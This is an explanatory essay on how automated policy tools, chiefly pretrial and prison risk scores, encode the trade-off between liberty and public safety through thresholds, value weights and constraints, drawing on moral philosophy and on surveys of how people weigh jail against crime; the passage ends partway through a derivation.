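# Encoding contested moral trade-offs, such as liberty versus public safety, in an automated policy system

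## What it means to put a moral trade-off into a machine

An automated policy system is software that makes or recommends public decisions by applying one rule, score or model to many cases. American governments use such systems to rank homeless people for permanent housing, choose which reports of child neglect to investigate, predict which students may drop out of high school, and advise judges on whether an arrested person should await trial at home or in jail. These decisions trade one good against another. Jail before trial may prevent a crime, but it takes liberty from a person who has not been convicted. A judge who works case by case can leave the balance between safety and liberty unstated, but in software someone has to set it with a number or a rule, which the system then applies to everybody.

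It is hard to estimate how much of government works this way in late 2026. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, described systems in criminal justice, education and benefits, and also showed why counts are scarce. A task force that New York City convened in 2018 spent months arguing over whether a spreadsheet counted as an automated system, and the city was reluctant to share data on the systems it used. The federal Bureau of Prisons automated its risk scoring in June 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), and every federal inmate now has a computed score. An inmate above the "low" risk category cannot use earned credits to leave prison early unless a warden makes an exception, so the score comes close to deciding early release by itself. Gerchick, Buskey and colleagues at the American Civil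 Liberties Union and Brown University describe tools for bail, child welfare and schools that are mostly advisory. States have begun to legislate. John P. Nelson's essay *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) mentions a broad Colorado law on high-risk AI systems and a Texas ban on developing AI for discriminatory purposes.

### A risk score for defendants awaiting trial

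Suppose a court uses a tool that estimates, from a defendant's age and criminal record, the probability p that the defendant will commit a serious crime if released before trial. The tool recommends detention if p is above a certain threshold and release if p is below it.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors to estimate separately whether a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, and be arrested again for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* tells courts to interpret the scores using a "release conditions matrix" that each locality draws up for itself. The same organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids calculating the scores by hand.

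A value judgment can enter the court's tool in four places: the outcome it predicts, the value weights in its objective, the threshold, and the constraints.

Designers must choose which outcome a tool predicts, and databases record arrests rather than "serious crime" itself. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) makes this point about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. COMPAS purports to measure reoffending, but its makers can observe only rearrest. PATTERN, the federal prison tool, has two outcomes. "General recidivism" means a return to federal custody or a rearrest for almost anything within three years of release, and "violent recidivism" means a rearrest for a suspected act of violence. In the same prison population, men in the "low" category of the general score had a recidivism rate of 32.7%, while those in the "low" category of the violent score had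 a rate of 9.2%. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr*, civil rights groups objected to the broad definition, arguing that a tool which equates any arrest with danger will label many people a threat without good reason. The same choice arises outside criminal justice. Santa Clara County in California ranked homeless people for housing by how much they were likely to cost public services. Levy and colleagues call that choice of outcome an ethical decision, since young people who cost little now may suffer more over a lifetime.

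A value weight is a number that sets how much one goal counts against another in the system's objective. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives such an objective for bail, defined as the expected number of violent crimes prevented minus c times the expected number of people detained. The value weight is c, "the cost of detention in units of crime prevented". The points in a risk score, by contrast, are statistical estimates. PATTERN gives a man of 25 or younger 35 points on the general scale and a man of 61 or older none, based on a regression on past releases. Those points reflect how age relates to rearrest, not how bad a rearrest is. The PSA's rules forbid courts to merge its three scores into one. Merging them would require a value weight for a missed court date against a violent arrest, and the rule leaves that judgment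 to the people who write the local matrix.

The **threshold** is the score at which the decision changes, from release to detention in the court's case. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) puts the PSA's violence flag at four points out of a possible seven.

A constraint is a limit that the system may not cross, however much good crossing it would do. PATTERN has one that favours safety. When an inmate's violent category is higher than the general one, the violent category overrides it. A constraint can also protect liberty. Many thoughtful people hold that the state may never lock up a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime, and a court that accepted this would never detain such a person on a prediction alone, whatever the score. Fairness rules are constraints too. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, without such a rule, the best policy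 under their objective is a single threshold for everyone. If the court must detain equal shares of each racial group, the best policy uses a separate threshold for each, for example 20% for one group and 10% for another. The court then prevents fewer crimes than it could without the rule, and it trades liberty for safety at a different rate for each group.

### The exchange rate inside a threshold

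An exchange rate is how much of one value a rule gives up to gain a unit of another. Every threshold implies an exchange rate, even if nobody wrote it down, and calculating it takes only a few steps.

Let D be the harm that detention does to the defendant, and H the harm that a serious crime does. Detention prevents a crime with probability p, so its expected benefit is p × H. Its cost is D, which the defendant bears for certain. Detention pays when

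p × H > D, or equivalently p > D/H.

The threshold is therefore D/H, the harm of one detention divided by the harm of one crime. A court that detains people at a 10% risk of crime has set D/H at one tenth, so it treats one crime as equal in harm to ten detentions. Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* does the same calculation for assault. If the state jails people who each have a 20% chance of committing an assault, it prevents one assault for every five people it jails.

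| Threshold | Detentions that count as much as one crime |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 |

The top row is realistic. Stevenson and Mayson report that in one validation study of COMPAS, even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court that jailed everyone in that group for a month would hold forty people for each such offence it prevented.

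The rate applies at the margin, to the lowest-risk person the rule detains. A court with a 10% threshold also detains people whose risk is 30% or 50%. If the average risk among its detainees is 25%, it jails four people for each crime prevented. An official who quotes that average makes the policy look less harsh than it is at the threshold, where the court jails ten people for each crime prevented.

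Long gives a fuller version, with a separate value for each of four results: detaining someone who would have offended, detaining someone who would not, releasing someone who offends and releasing someone who does not. The threshold reduces to D/H if detention is equally bad for everyone detained. If an official instead counts detention as no loss when the detainee would have offended, the threshold becomes D/(D + H), which is always lower. For a crime twice as bad as a detention, it falls from 50% to 33%. The choice of threshold therefore depends on a disputed moral judgment about whose suffering counts. Stevenson and Mayson count the detainee's suffering in full, because American law forbids punishment before trial and a court therefore may not discount the harm to someone it has not convicted.

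Some simplifications matter more than they appear to. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their version treats all violent crimes as equally harmful, treats all detentions as equally harmful, and leaves out long-run effects. Jail can hurt a detainee's family and neighbourhood, and a crime can frighten people far from it. Also, p has to be the chance that detention prevents a crime, which is not quite the same as the chance that police will rearrest a released defendant. The larger objection is that detention may violate a right as well as cause a harm, and Long leaves open how to weigh the risk of a rights violation against the risk of a harm. Some philosophers deny that D and H can be measured on a common scale.

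A detention threshold implies a rate for trading detentions against crimes prevented, and the tool's recommendations follow that rate whether or not anyone considered it. The threshold is therefore limited evidence of what the people who chose it believed. A county may have settled on 10% because its jail was full, or because a neighbouring county used that figure, without ever thinking about whether to accept ten detentions to prevent one crime.

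### What data can settle

The formula separates a factual question from a moral one. The value of p is a factual question, and better records, larger samples and better models can improve the estimate. No amount of arrest data can determine D/H, which depends on how bad one thinks detention is compared with a crime. Two judges can therefore agree that a defendant's risk is 15% and still disagree about whether to detain. A judge who thinks a crime is as bad as ten detentions would detain the defendant, while one who thinks it is as bad as five would not.

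For this reason, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) recommends separating the statistical problem of estimating risk from the policy problem of deciding how to respond to it. The policy problem includes where to set the threshold and whether detention is the right response when supervision or treatment might work instead.

When officials defend a tool by its accuracy, they often confuse how well it predicts with the value judgment in setting its cutoffs. They usually cite the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. For PATTERN it was between 0.75 and 0.79 in the Department of Justice's latest figures as of 2022, which is high for tools of this type. But AUC depends only on the order in which the tool ranks people, so moving the cutoff between "low" and "medium"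 does not change it. Gerchick and colleagues criticize agencies for treating AUC as validation of the tool anyway, which presents a choice about the value of freedom as a mathematical result.

Factual estimates and value judgments cannot be perfectly separated. Choosing which outcome to predict involves both, since one has to decide what counts as a crime worth preventing before estimating its probability. Factual errors can also have the same effect as a value judgment. In Long's example, a flaw in the tool makes a score of 8 mean an 80% risk for white defendants but a 60% risk for black defendants. A judge who detains everyone at 8 then unknowingly applies a lower threshold to black defendants. PATTERN is a milder case, in which coding errors had the same effect on inmates near the line between low and medium risk as a change of policy would. Outside consultants found the errors in the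 way its developers had built it. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that a provisional corrected version would move 5,130 of 122,891 men across that line, in one direction or the other.

### Agreement on the values, disagreement on the rate

The word "contested" hardly applies to liberty and safety themselves. The public administration scholar Barry Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens about public values, which he defines as the rights, duties and principles on which a society broadly agrees. More than 90% supported physical liberty, and more than 90% supported physical safety and security, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Bozeman divides these values into "consensus" and "contested", and with support this high, both belong in the consensus group.

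People can endorse both liberty and public safety in a questionnaire without having to choose between them. Bozeman also gave respondents short decision stories in which they had to act on their values, and their answers became inconsistent. That finding concerns public values in general and doesn't show how people would choose between jail and crime, but it suggests that a list of agreed values will not yield a threshold.

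American constitutional doctrine permits detention before trial when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, but it does not specify how to weigh them. Stevenson and Mayson ask whether jailing ten people for thirty days each would be justified if it averted one armed robbery, and they find nothing close to a consensus among courts, legislatures or scholars. Their own survey estimates of D/H, the harm of detention relative to the harm of crime, imply that detention is justified only at risk levels far above any that current tools can identify. A moral trade-off is contested when nearly everyone accepts both values but people disagree about which should take priority and how much of one to give up for the other.

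### Who has set the numbers

Partnership on AI's *Requirement 7*, part of a set of standards for risk tools in criminal justice, states that setting thresholds is a policy choice that toolmakers should not make alone. California's bail law S.B. 10 would have given that choice to a panel. The First Step Act, the 2018 federal prison reform that led to PATTERN, gave it to the Attorney General.

The Virginia General Assembly's *2015 Code of Virginia* (2015) set the threshold in the statute itself. Prisoners convicted of certain sexual offences were referred for further evaluation, and possible confinement after their sentence, if they scored five or more on the Static-99, a short statistical instrument for predicting sexual reoffending. For some offences against children under 13, a score of four was enough. The lower threshold fits the formula well, since a greater H makes D/H smaller. A threshold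 in a statute is public, and only legislators can change it, but it also ties the state to one instrument even as the science changes. The Virginia General Assembly's *VA SB267* (2018) revised the screening provision. Officials now approve the instrument and the criteria, and according to the Virginia Public Access Project's summary, they must report both to legislative committees, along with the number of prisoners referred.

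The federal case shows that an agency can change a threshold without telling the public. In spring 2020, as COVID-19 spread through the prisons, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to prioritize home confinement for inmates who posed minimal risk. ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* reported that the Bureau was by then using a stricter definition of "minimum", taken from an unpublished draft policy. Under the 2019 rules, men who scored 21 or less were in the minimum category for violence. The new chart required 6 or less. Blayne Davis, an inmate serving time for fraud, scored 7, one point too high. Brandon Garrett, a Duke law professor who studies such tools, told ProPublica, "If you change the cut points, you've effectively changed the instrument." A Bureau spokesman confirmed that it had revised the categories without informing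 the public, and said that the 2019 figures were only interim.

The drop from 21 to 6 looks more drastic than it was, because the Department had also revised the points behind the score in January 2020, putting the two figures on different scales. The share of inmates on the favourable side of the cutoff is a better guide. ProPublica put it at roughly 20% under the 2019 rules, and the National Institute of Justice counts for November 2020 give about 16%, although releases in between would also have lowered the share. The Department did publish the new ranges, in a June 2020 report.

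Two years later the Department moved the line the other way, this time openly. In April 2022 it announced that the Attorney General had ordered new cut points for the general score. Its stated aims were to give inmates more chances to earn early transfer, reduce racial disparities, and continue to protect public safety. It estimated that the share of men in the two lower-risk categories would rise from 44.0% to 55.2%, and among black men from 31.7% to 43.1%. It kept the cut points for violence unchanged as what it called a public safety check.

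The published rates give a rough estimate of the resulting trade-off. The cutoff between low and medium risk of violence falls somewhere between the low group's violent rearrest rate of 9.2% and the medium group's rate of 20.2%. By the formula, this cutoff treats one violent rearrest as at least as bad as five refusals of early transfer. The true figure is probably higher, because delaying a transfer prevents only some of the rearrests that would occur over three years. For the general score, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about one and a half refusals per rearrest. The Department published no such ratio. The 2020 and 2022 changes did not need a vote in Congress, because the First Step Act had left the categories to the Attorney General.

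## Can liberty and safety be weighed on one scale?

Officials who set any cut point in the federal prison tool treat freedom and safety as amounts that can be exchanged at some rate. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the two values can be exchanged this way. Four accounts have shaped the debate, and a programmer would write a different rule under each.

### Four accounts and the rules they imply

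Many lawyers see a trade-off between liberty and safety. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that a competent government usually sits on a "security-liberty frontier", where it cannot increase one without reducing the other. They described the government's task as finding the point that "maximizes the joint benefits of security and liberty" (quoted in Macdonald 2009, *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*). Judge Richard Posner similarly wrote that a right has the correct scope when widening it slightly would reduce safety more than it increased liberty, and narrowing it slightly would reduce liberty more than it increased safety. In software, this becomes a weighted sum of the two values, and the system picks the option with the highest total. A court tool that recommends detention whenever p exceeds D/H works this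 way.

Ronald Dworkin and Robert Nozick argued against treating rights as one more quantity to add up with other benefits and harms. Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a right holds even when the community as a whole would gain by overriding it. He allowed exceptions, for instance to prevent a catastrophe or to protect someone else's right. Nozick's "side constraints", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), are stricter. He distinguished a duty not to violate rights from a goal of keeping the total number of violations low. An official who jails one innocent person to prevent two kidnappings lowers the total but violates the duty. A programmer who accepted Nozick's view would write a constraint that removes every option that jails an unconvicted person on the basis of a prediction, and would run it before the system adds up benefits and harms.

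John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave the basic liberties lexical priority over economic and social gains. Lexical priority works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. If a programmer applied it literally to liberty and safety, safety would almost never count, because two options almost never tie exactly on liberty. Rawls saw the general difficulty and wanted the higher-ranked principle to set a definite requirement that a society can meet. The system would then discard the options that fail the liberty requirement and choose the safest of the rest. Safety can also justify restricting a liberty. Rawls held that the state may do this only for the sake of liberty, but he accepted some restrictions to keep public order, since everyone needs order to exercise any liberty.

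Isaiah Berlin thought that values such as liberty, equality and mercy conflict and have no common measure, and Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have since worked out what that would mean for choice. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Berlin's view to software. If he was right, a formula that gives every outcome one number must weight the values arbitrarily, contradict itself from one context to another, or leave some of them out. The usual technical response is to measure liberty and safety separately and return the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on one value without losing on the other.

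| Account | What the programmer writes | Result for a defendant with a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Add weighted liberty and safety, take the highest total | Detain if the threshold is below 30% |
| Constraint | Remove any option that jails on a prediction alone | Release |
| Lexical priority | Meet the liberty requirement, then take the safest option left | Release, unless public order itself is at stake |
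| No common measure | Keep two separate measures, return the frontier | No recommendation, a judge decides |

### The small-improvement argument

Values are incommensurable if they share no unit of measurement. Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that this alone does not make a choice hard. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement plainly adds more to a person's well-being. Similarly, nobody needs a unit to know that a city should not jail a thousand people for a month to prevent the theft of one bicycle.

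The difficulty lies in closer cases, as Chang's small-improvement argument shows. Her example compares apple pie with lemon sorbet, but the argument also applies to bail. Policy A jails 100 defendants before trial and prevents 10 serious crimes. Policy B releases them all. Policy A+ jails the same 100 people and prevents 11 serious crimes. An official comparing the three policies knows all these facts and has thought hard about them.

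1. The official judges that neither A nor B is better.
2. A+ is better than A, because it prevents one more crime at the same cost in liberty.
3. The official still does not judge A+ to be better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.
5. A is therefore neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal to it.

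No single score can reproduce these judgments. Suppose a system gives each option one number. By step 1, neither A nor B has the higher number, so their numbers are equal. By step 2, A+ has a higher number than A, and therefore than B, which contradicts step 3. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, attributes the problem to the use of real numbers, because one real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

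Chang calls the missing relation parity. Two options are on a par if they are similar in overall value but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not equal. Raz accepted the small-improvement argument but concluded that such options cannot be compared at all. He said a person may still choose the pear over the banana because she wants it. Chang replies that this either counts the want twice or changes the question, since a want that matters to the choice should have been part of the comparison from the start. If A and B are incomparable, a public official cannot use reason to choose between them, but if they are on a par, the official can still compare them and choose for reasons.

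Some philosophers reject step 5. A minority think that a correct ranking always exists and that people in hard cases don't know it. Others think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so no fact settles the borderline cases. Chang has used a "chaining" argument, which moves from a clearly comparable pair to a hard one by small steps, to defend the claim that such options are comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the puzzle of taking grains from a heap one at a time, and that it relies on the vagueness of "comparable". *Parity and Comparability* attacks the same stage of the argument. These objections count against parity more than they support the single score. If "better" is vague, no exact weight is the correct one. Only the view that people don't know the true ranking would save the score in principle, and it gives an official no way to find the right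 number.

Pareto frontiers avoid the contradiction but give little help with the decision. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both lie on a frontier, because each does better on one dimension. A frontier of bail policies would include, alongside sensible ones, a policy that jails a thousand people to prevent a single assault, provided no other policy prevents it with fewer detentions. In Wang's view, it also doesn't help to write the principles in ordinary language, as in Constitutional AI, a method for training language models on a list of written principles. Training still settles the trade-offs in a single numerical reward.

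Another idea is to score each option with a range instead of a point. Chang discusses a rule proposed by the philosopher Joshua Gert, on which one option is better than another only if its whole range is above the other's. The rule allows for hard choices, but it also fails to settle some easy ones. If A scores between 3 and 5, and the slightly better A+ between 3.2 and 5.2, the ranges overlap and the system cannot rank A+ above A, even though A+ prevents one more crime with no added downside.

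Wang's own proposal does better on this point. The system holds several morally permissible sets of weights and acts only when they all support the same decision. Suppose one set counts a crime as bad as 5 detentions and another as bad as 15. Policy A prevents 10 crimes and requires 100 detentions, so it fails under the first set, where those crimes are equivalent to 50 detentions, and passes under the second, where they are equivalent to 150. Preventing one more crime, as A+ does, doesn't resolve the disagreement (the totals become 55 and 165), although A+ ranks above A under both sets. In an individual case, such a system would recommend release below a risk of about 7% and detention above 20%, and refer cases in between to a person. Wang offers this as a concept and has not built it. Someone would also still have to decide that 5 and 15 are permissible and 50 is not, which is a smaller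 judgment than picking one number but of the same type.

### Waldron against the image of balance

In *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron questioned each step of an argument that officials often make when they seek new powers after an attack. They argue that we must balance liberty against safety, that the danger has grown, and that we must therefore give up some liberty to restore the balance.

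He first asked who "we" are. A person who gives up some of her own liberty for her own safety makes a trade, but a majority that gives up a few people's liberty for its own safety needs a different justification, one that explains why this is fair to those few. Macdonald observes that anti-terrorism laws restrict only a small part of the population, often members of ethnic minorities. A 2001 British law allowed the government to hold foreign terrorist suspects, but not British ones, indefinitely without trial. A weighted sum doesn't capture this issue because it adds up units of liberty without recording whose they are.

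The people who gain safety from a policy can also be the ones who lose liberty under it. Colgate University's *How Does a Country Balance Its National Security With Civil Liberties* (2022) describes a cartoon map of Chicago in which a downtown neighbourhood pleads for unusual police powers while the American Civil Liberties Union denounces them from the suburbs. People who live with violence may want such powers most, but they may also be the people whom the police stop and search. That makes the policy easier to defend than one that puts the whole burden on outsiders, though a young man in jail and his elderly neighbour still do not share the gains and losses equally.

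Waldron also doubted that giving up liberty reliably buys safety. A new power may satisfy the public's wish to see something done without preventing any attacks. It may also make people less safe from the state that holds it. Macdonald adds that the image of scales doesn't support the idea of a trade. He imagines scales holding twelve units of liberty and twelve of security, each worth one unit of welfare. After an attack, a unit of security yields only half as much welfare. The government can restore the balance by converting four units of liberty into security, so that each side yields eight units of welfare. Or it can add twelve units of security and leave liberty alone, so that each side yields twelve.

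Posner and Vermeule would argue that advanced democracies rarely overlook chances to increase safety or liberty without reducing the other. Macdonald's examples suggest otherwise. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and inspectors did not check 95% of such containers. Inspecting more of them would have restricted nobody's freedom much. In Britain, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the power to detain foreign suspects indefinitely in December 2004. Baroness Hale reasoned that if the government had not found it necessary to lock up British suspects, it could not be necessary to lock up foreign ones. Nobody knows whether American bail courts are also missing such chances. As of 2018 there was almost no evidence about how far measures short of jail prevent serious violence before trial. Without that evidence, a court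 cannot tell whether jailing a defendant makes the public any safer than a milder measure would.

Waldron finally objects to the inference that greater danger justifies weaker rights. People adopted rights partly to restrain governments when restricting liberty looks useful, and a right that shrinks with every rise in risk gives little protection at those moments. Richard Posner disagrees, arguing that September 11 changed the relative weights of liberty and safety, and so the proper scope of rights. In the court's tool, the threshold D/H stays the same when crime rises, but each defendant's p goes up once analysts recalibrate the model. More people then exceed the threshold, and the jail population grows even though no official has decided that liberty should count for less.

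### The reply that someone must compare

Defenders of balancing have a strong answer, which is that courts and legislatures have to choose between policies, and every choice gives liberty and safety some relative weight. Mayson writes in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) that the risk threshold for bail may be "implicit or explicit, but it cannot be avoided". Potential victims have rights too, so an appeal to rights does not by itself show which side should give way. Even politicians who reject the idea of a balance return to it. In his 2009 inaugural address, Barack Obama dismissed the choice between safety and ideals as false, but a few months later he placed himself between people who would almost never put security first and people who would allow anything for its sake.

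This reply shows that officials must compare policies, but not that they must add up their effects into a total. An official can instead ask whether one policy treats a minority unfairly, or whether either has evidence behind it. Waldron's objections are best read as a list of what a comparison should include. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would have courts require clear legislative approval before the executive restricts liberty, so that a body with many members makes the comparison. But legislators need facts to compare policies, and on national security the executive holds those facts. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, warns that state secrecy can block review even after the event, and that partisanship can spoil that review when the information does come out.

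Another reply would put safety first. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considers whether people can enjoy their rights only if they are already secure against violent attack. He draws on Henry Shue's book *Basic Rights*, which treats a right as basic if people need it to enjoy any other right. Someone too afraid to leave home, for example, gets little from the freedom to attend a meeting. If that is correct, accepting more danger for the sake of rights is self-defeating, and a programmer might reverse Rawls's order by ranking safety above liberty.

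The argument supports a minimum of safety better than it supports further increases. If people in a town can already walk safely to a meeting, they have the safety their rights depend on, and jailing fifty more defendants to prevent one more assault would only make the town slightly safer. Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* also argues that liberty and security are in most circumstances preconditions of each other, in a "hostile symbiosis" where each can also threaten the other. Jail, for example, takes away detainees' freedom and also makes them less safe by exposing them to assault.

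How liberty and safety are weighed depends heavily on what the programmer counts as safety. Waldron (2012) complains in *Safety and Security* that writers define liberty carefully but leave security vague, though the trade-off depends on both. A city could measure safety by the number of violent crimes, by how frightened people are, or by the risk its most exposed residents face, and each measure would favour different policies. A tool trained on rearrest records uses a rough version of the first measure.

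### Alexy's weight formula

Constitutional courts in Germany and many other countries balance rights against public aims as a matter of routine, and the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to state the logic of what they do in a formula. In simplified notation, for a conflict between liberty (L) and safety (S),

W = (I_L × A_L × R_L) / (I_S × A_S × R_S).

I_L is how seriously the measure would interfere with liberty, and I_S is how seriously safety would suffer without the measure. Alexy grades each as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). A is the abstract weight of each principle, apart from the case at hand. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side, which is 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if not evidently false. Liberty prevails if W is above 1, and safety prevails if it is below 1. At exactly 1 the two sides are tied, and Alexy leaves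 the decision to the legislature.

Suppose a court considers jailing a defendant to prevent a violent attack. The loss of liberty is serious (4) and certain (1). The attack would also be serious (4), but the assumption that this defendant would commit one is only "not evidently false" (1/4). The court gives both principles the same abstract weight, so the abstract weights cancel out. W is 4 / (4 × 1/4) = 4, and the court must release the defendant. Now suppose the court considers an electronic ankle monitor instead, a moderate interference (2), and better evidence of danger makes the assumption "plausible" (1/2). W is 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1, a tie.

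The formula is useful because it makes a court state each judgment separately and, unlike the image of scales, accounts for weak evidence. If the abstract weights are equal and the loss of liberty is certain, safety prevails when R_S > I_L / I_S, which has the same form as the detention threshold, p > D/H. The match is imperfect because R is a grade of how well evidence supports an assumption, while p is the chance of a crime.

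The coarse scale creates another problem, because calling the loss of liberty "serious" can rule out a win for safety before anyone looks at the defendant's risk. If the court also treats that loss as certain and gives both principles equal weight, W cannot fall below 1, because the safety side cannot exceed 4 × 1. Alexy also considered a finer scale, which would soften this effect, but the court would still have to choose the label.

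The values 1, 2 and 4 are also open to doubt. Legal argument may show that one interference is worse than another, but rarely that it is twice as bad. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3, the ankle monitor would score 2 / (3 × 1/2), or about 1.33, and liberty would prevail where it previously tied, even though the judge had made the same judgments in words. Jürgen Habermas objected more fundamentally that courts have no rational standard for such weighing, so they do it arbitrarily or by habit, and that rights lose their firmness once judges treat them as one more value to weigh. Alexy answered that people do make sound judgments of degree. His example was a duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets, which interferes only lightly with the tobacco trade, while the dangers of smoking are serious. He is right about that case, but it is an easy one, like the pie and the lifetime's achievement.

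The numbers in Alexy's formula stand for judgments that a court has to defend in its reasons. He did not intend them to replace legal argument. A tool built on the formula would do the arithmetic without that defence, unless officials had to publish their grounds for every grade.

### Equal risk, with and without a criminal charge

Mayson tests these ideas by imagining a state that runs its risk tool on everyone who visits the Department of Motor Vehicles and proposes to detain those with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would be outraged. But 16% is the arrest rate for defendants whom a Florida tool classed as high risk, and courts detain defendants on similar predictions. Unless the criminal charge makes a moral difference, the state should treat the driver and the defendant alike. Mayson concludes that the state has no more authority to detain a defendant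 for general dangerousness than to detain anyone else who poses an equal risk. She calls this the parity principle, which is unrelated to Chang's parity.

The charge may be good evidence that a person is dangerous, but the estimate of risk already includes that. Mayson denies that the charge also lowers the risk at which detention becomes acceptable. Under several theories it does, because a defendant who has probably committed a crime may have forfeited some protection or may owe fellow citizens some reassurance. These theories all rely on unproven guilt, and fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction. Mayson admits that this objection is answerable. A defender of these theories could accept a lower standard of proof for a short detention, but would then have to say which charges count, how strong the evidence must be, and how much restraint each charge permits.

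Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan argue that a state bears direct responsibility for what a dangerous person does after it releases them from custody, whereas it merely fails to prevent a crime by someone it never held. Mayson replies that this assumes the state was entitled to keep the defendant. Suppose officials quarantine a nurse after she has treated Ebola patients, then release her, and she assaults someone a week later. Nobody would blame the state for letting her go, because it had no right to hold her any longer.

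On the trade-off account, the charge could matter if it made detention cheaper. Mayson tests this for aggravated assault, using published estimates of $40,300 for detaining an average felony defendant before trial and $119,812 for the full cost of an assault. The expected benefit of detention exceeds its cost when the risk is above 40,300 / 119,812, or 33.64%. For someone not already in custody, she adds a generous $900 for the arrest, which raises the threshold to 34.39%. The charge therefore makes a difference only to people whose risk falls between these thresholds, a range of three quarters of a percentage point, and no tool can identify them. Both thresholds are far above the 8.6% rate of rearrest for violence within six months among defendants whom the Public Safety Assessment flagged in an early evaluation. The thresholds are probably too low, because the cost of detention values 90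 days of freedom at about $1,050, which the researchers who produced that estimate think is likely an underestimate.

A constraint supports the same conclusion. If the state may never jail a responsible adult on a prediction alone, that protects the defendant as much as the driver, and a stronger duty to prevent crime does not lift the prohibition. That duty may require the state to offer support or supervision instead. Rawls's principle also favours equal treatment, since it gives everyone the same basic liberties. Someone who believes that liberty and safety have no common measure can accept the parity principle too, because it compares one person's liberty with another's, not with safety. Under this principle, a program may use the charge to estimate p but may not lower the threshold because of it.

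The principle does not set the threshold. Mayson thinks a high enough risk can justify detention, and if so, her principle would also permit the state to detain the driver. American law already allows quarantine and the commitment of people courts find dangerous. She suggests requiring at least a substantial likelihood of serious violent crime within six months, but leaves open whether "substantial" means 5%, 30% or 60%.

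### What "no single answer" establishes

If Berlin and Chang are right, no calculation can show that one exchange rate between liberty and safety is the only correct one. A court that adopts a 20% threshold must therefore defend it as a decision. This holds even if everybody agrees. Wang imagines a panel of ethics experts who share the same values and are certain that no precise set of weights is the right one. They would still face a hard choice. Disagreement between people and the difficulty of combining their rankings by a vote are additional problems.

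Some thresholds are still better than others. An official can reject a policy that does worse than another on both liberty and safety, one whose harms outweigh its benefits under every permissible set of weights, or one that holds the accused to a lower threshold than everyone else. A machine can also apply a rule once somebody has chosen it. Wang describes how this worked with donated livers in the United States, where wider sharing reaches sicker patients but takes longer and costs more. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation rules, each of which ranks patients automatically when an organ arrives. They identified the rules that did worse than another on every count, plotted the trade-offs among the rest, and left the choice among those to the policy community.

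## Measuring how much liberty people would give up for safety

A democracy that has to set a threshold for detention might begin by finding out how its citizens weigh the harm of detention against the harm of crime. Some researchers have tried to measure this by asking people to choose between harms or between policies. Others have calculated which values would justify past decisions. If these methods consistently produced the same ratio, officials could use it as D/H, the harm of one detention divided by the harm of one crime, and calculate the threshold from it.

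### Jail time as a measure of harm

Stevenson and Mayson estimated D/H by asking people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a crime, a method they call relative harm valuation. Stevenson described the survey on the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first list what would be hard about being in jail and about being a crime victim, to bring both experiences to mind. They then choose between, for example, a month in jail and a burglary. Those who choose jail get the question again with a longer term, such as a year. After a few choices, respondents say how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. They do this for burglary, robbery and serious assault.

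The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. The answers were similar across race, gender and social class. Mayson and Stevenson add in The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* that nearly a third of respondents had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had. This group's median answers were almost identical to everyone else's, which makes it less likely that people without such experience were overestimating how bad jail is.

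Economists more often ask how much money people would pay to avoid a crime, but a rich person can offer more than a poor one to avoid the same crime. Comparing jail directly with crime removes that distortion. The survey also asks each respondent to imagine being both the detainee and the victim. Stevenson expected that if she asked about George going to jail and Maria being burgled, people would assume George had done something bad and care less about his suffering. The design borrows from Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

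### From jail days to a threshold

These answers fit into the threshold formula. Suppose a detention lasts t days, and people consider a crime as bad as h days in jail. If the harm of jail grows in proportion to its length, D/H equals t/h, and detention pays when

p > t / h,

where p is the chance that the defendant would commit the crime during those t days.

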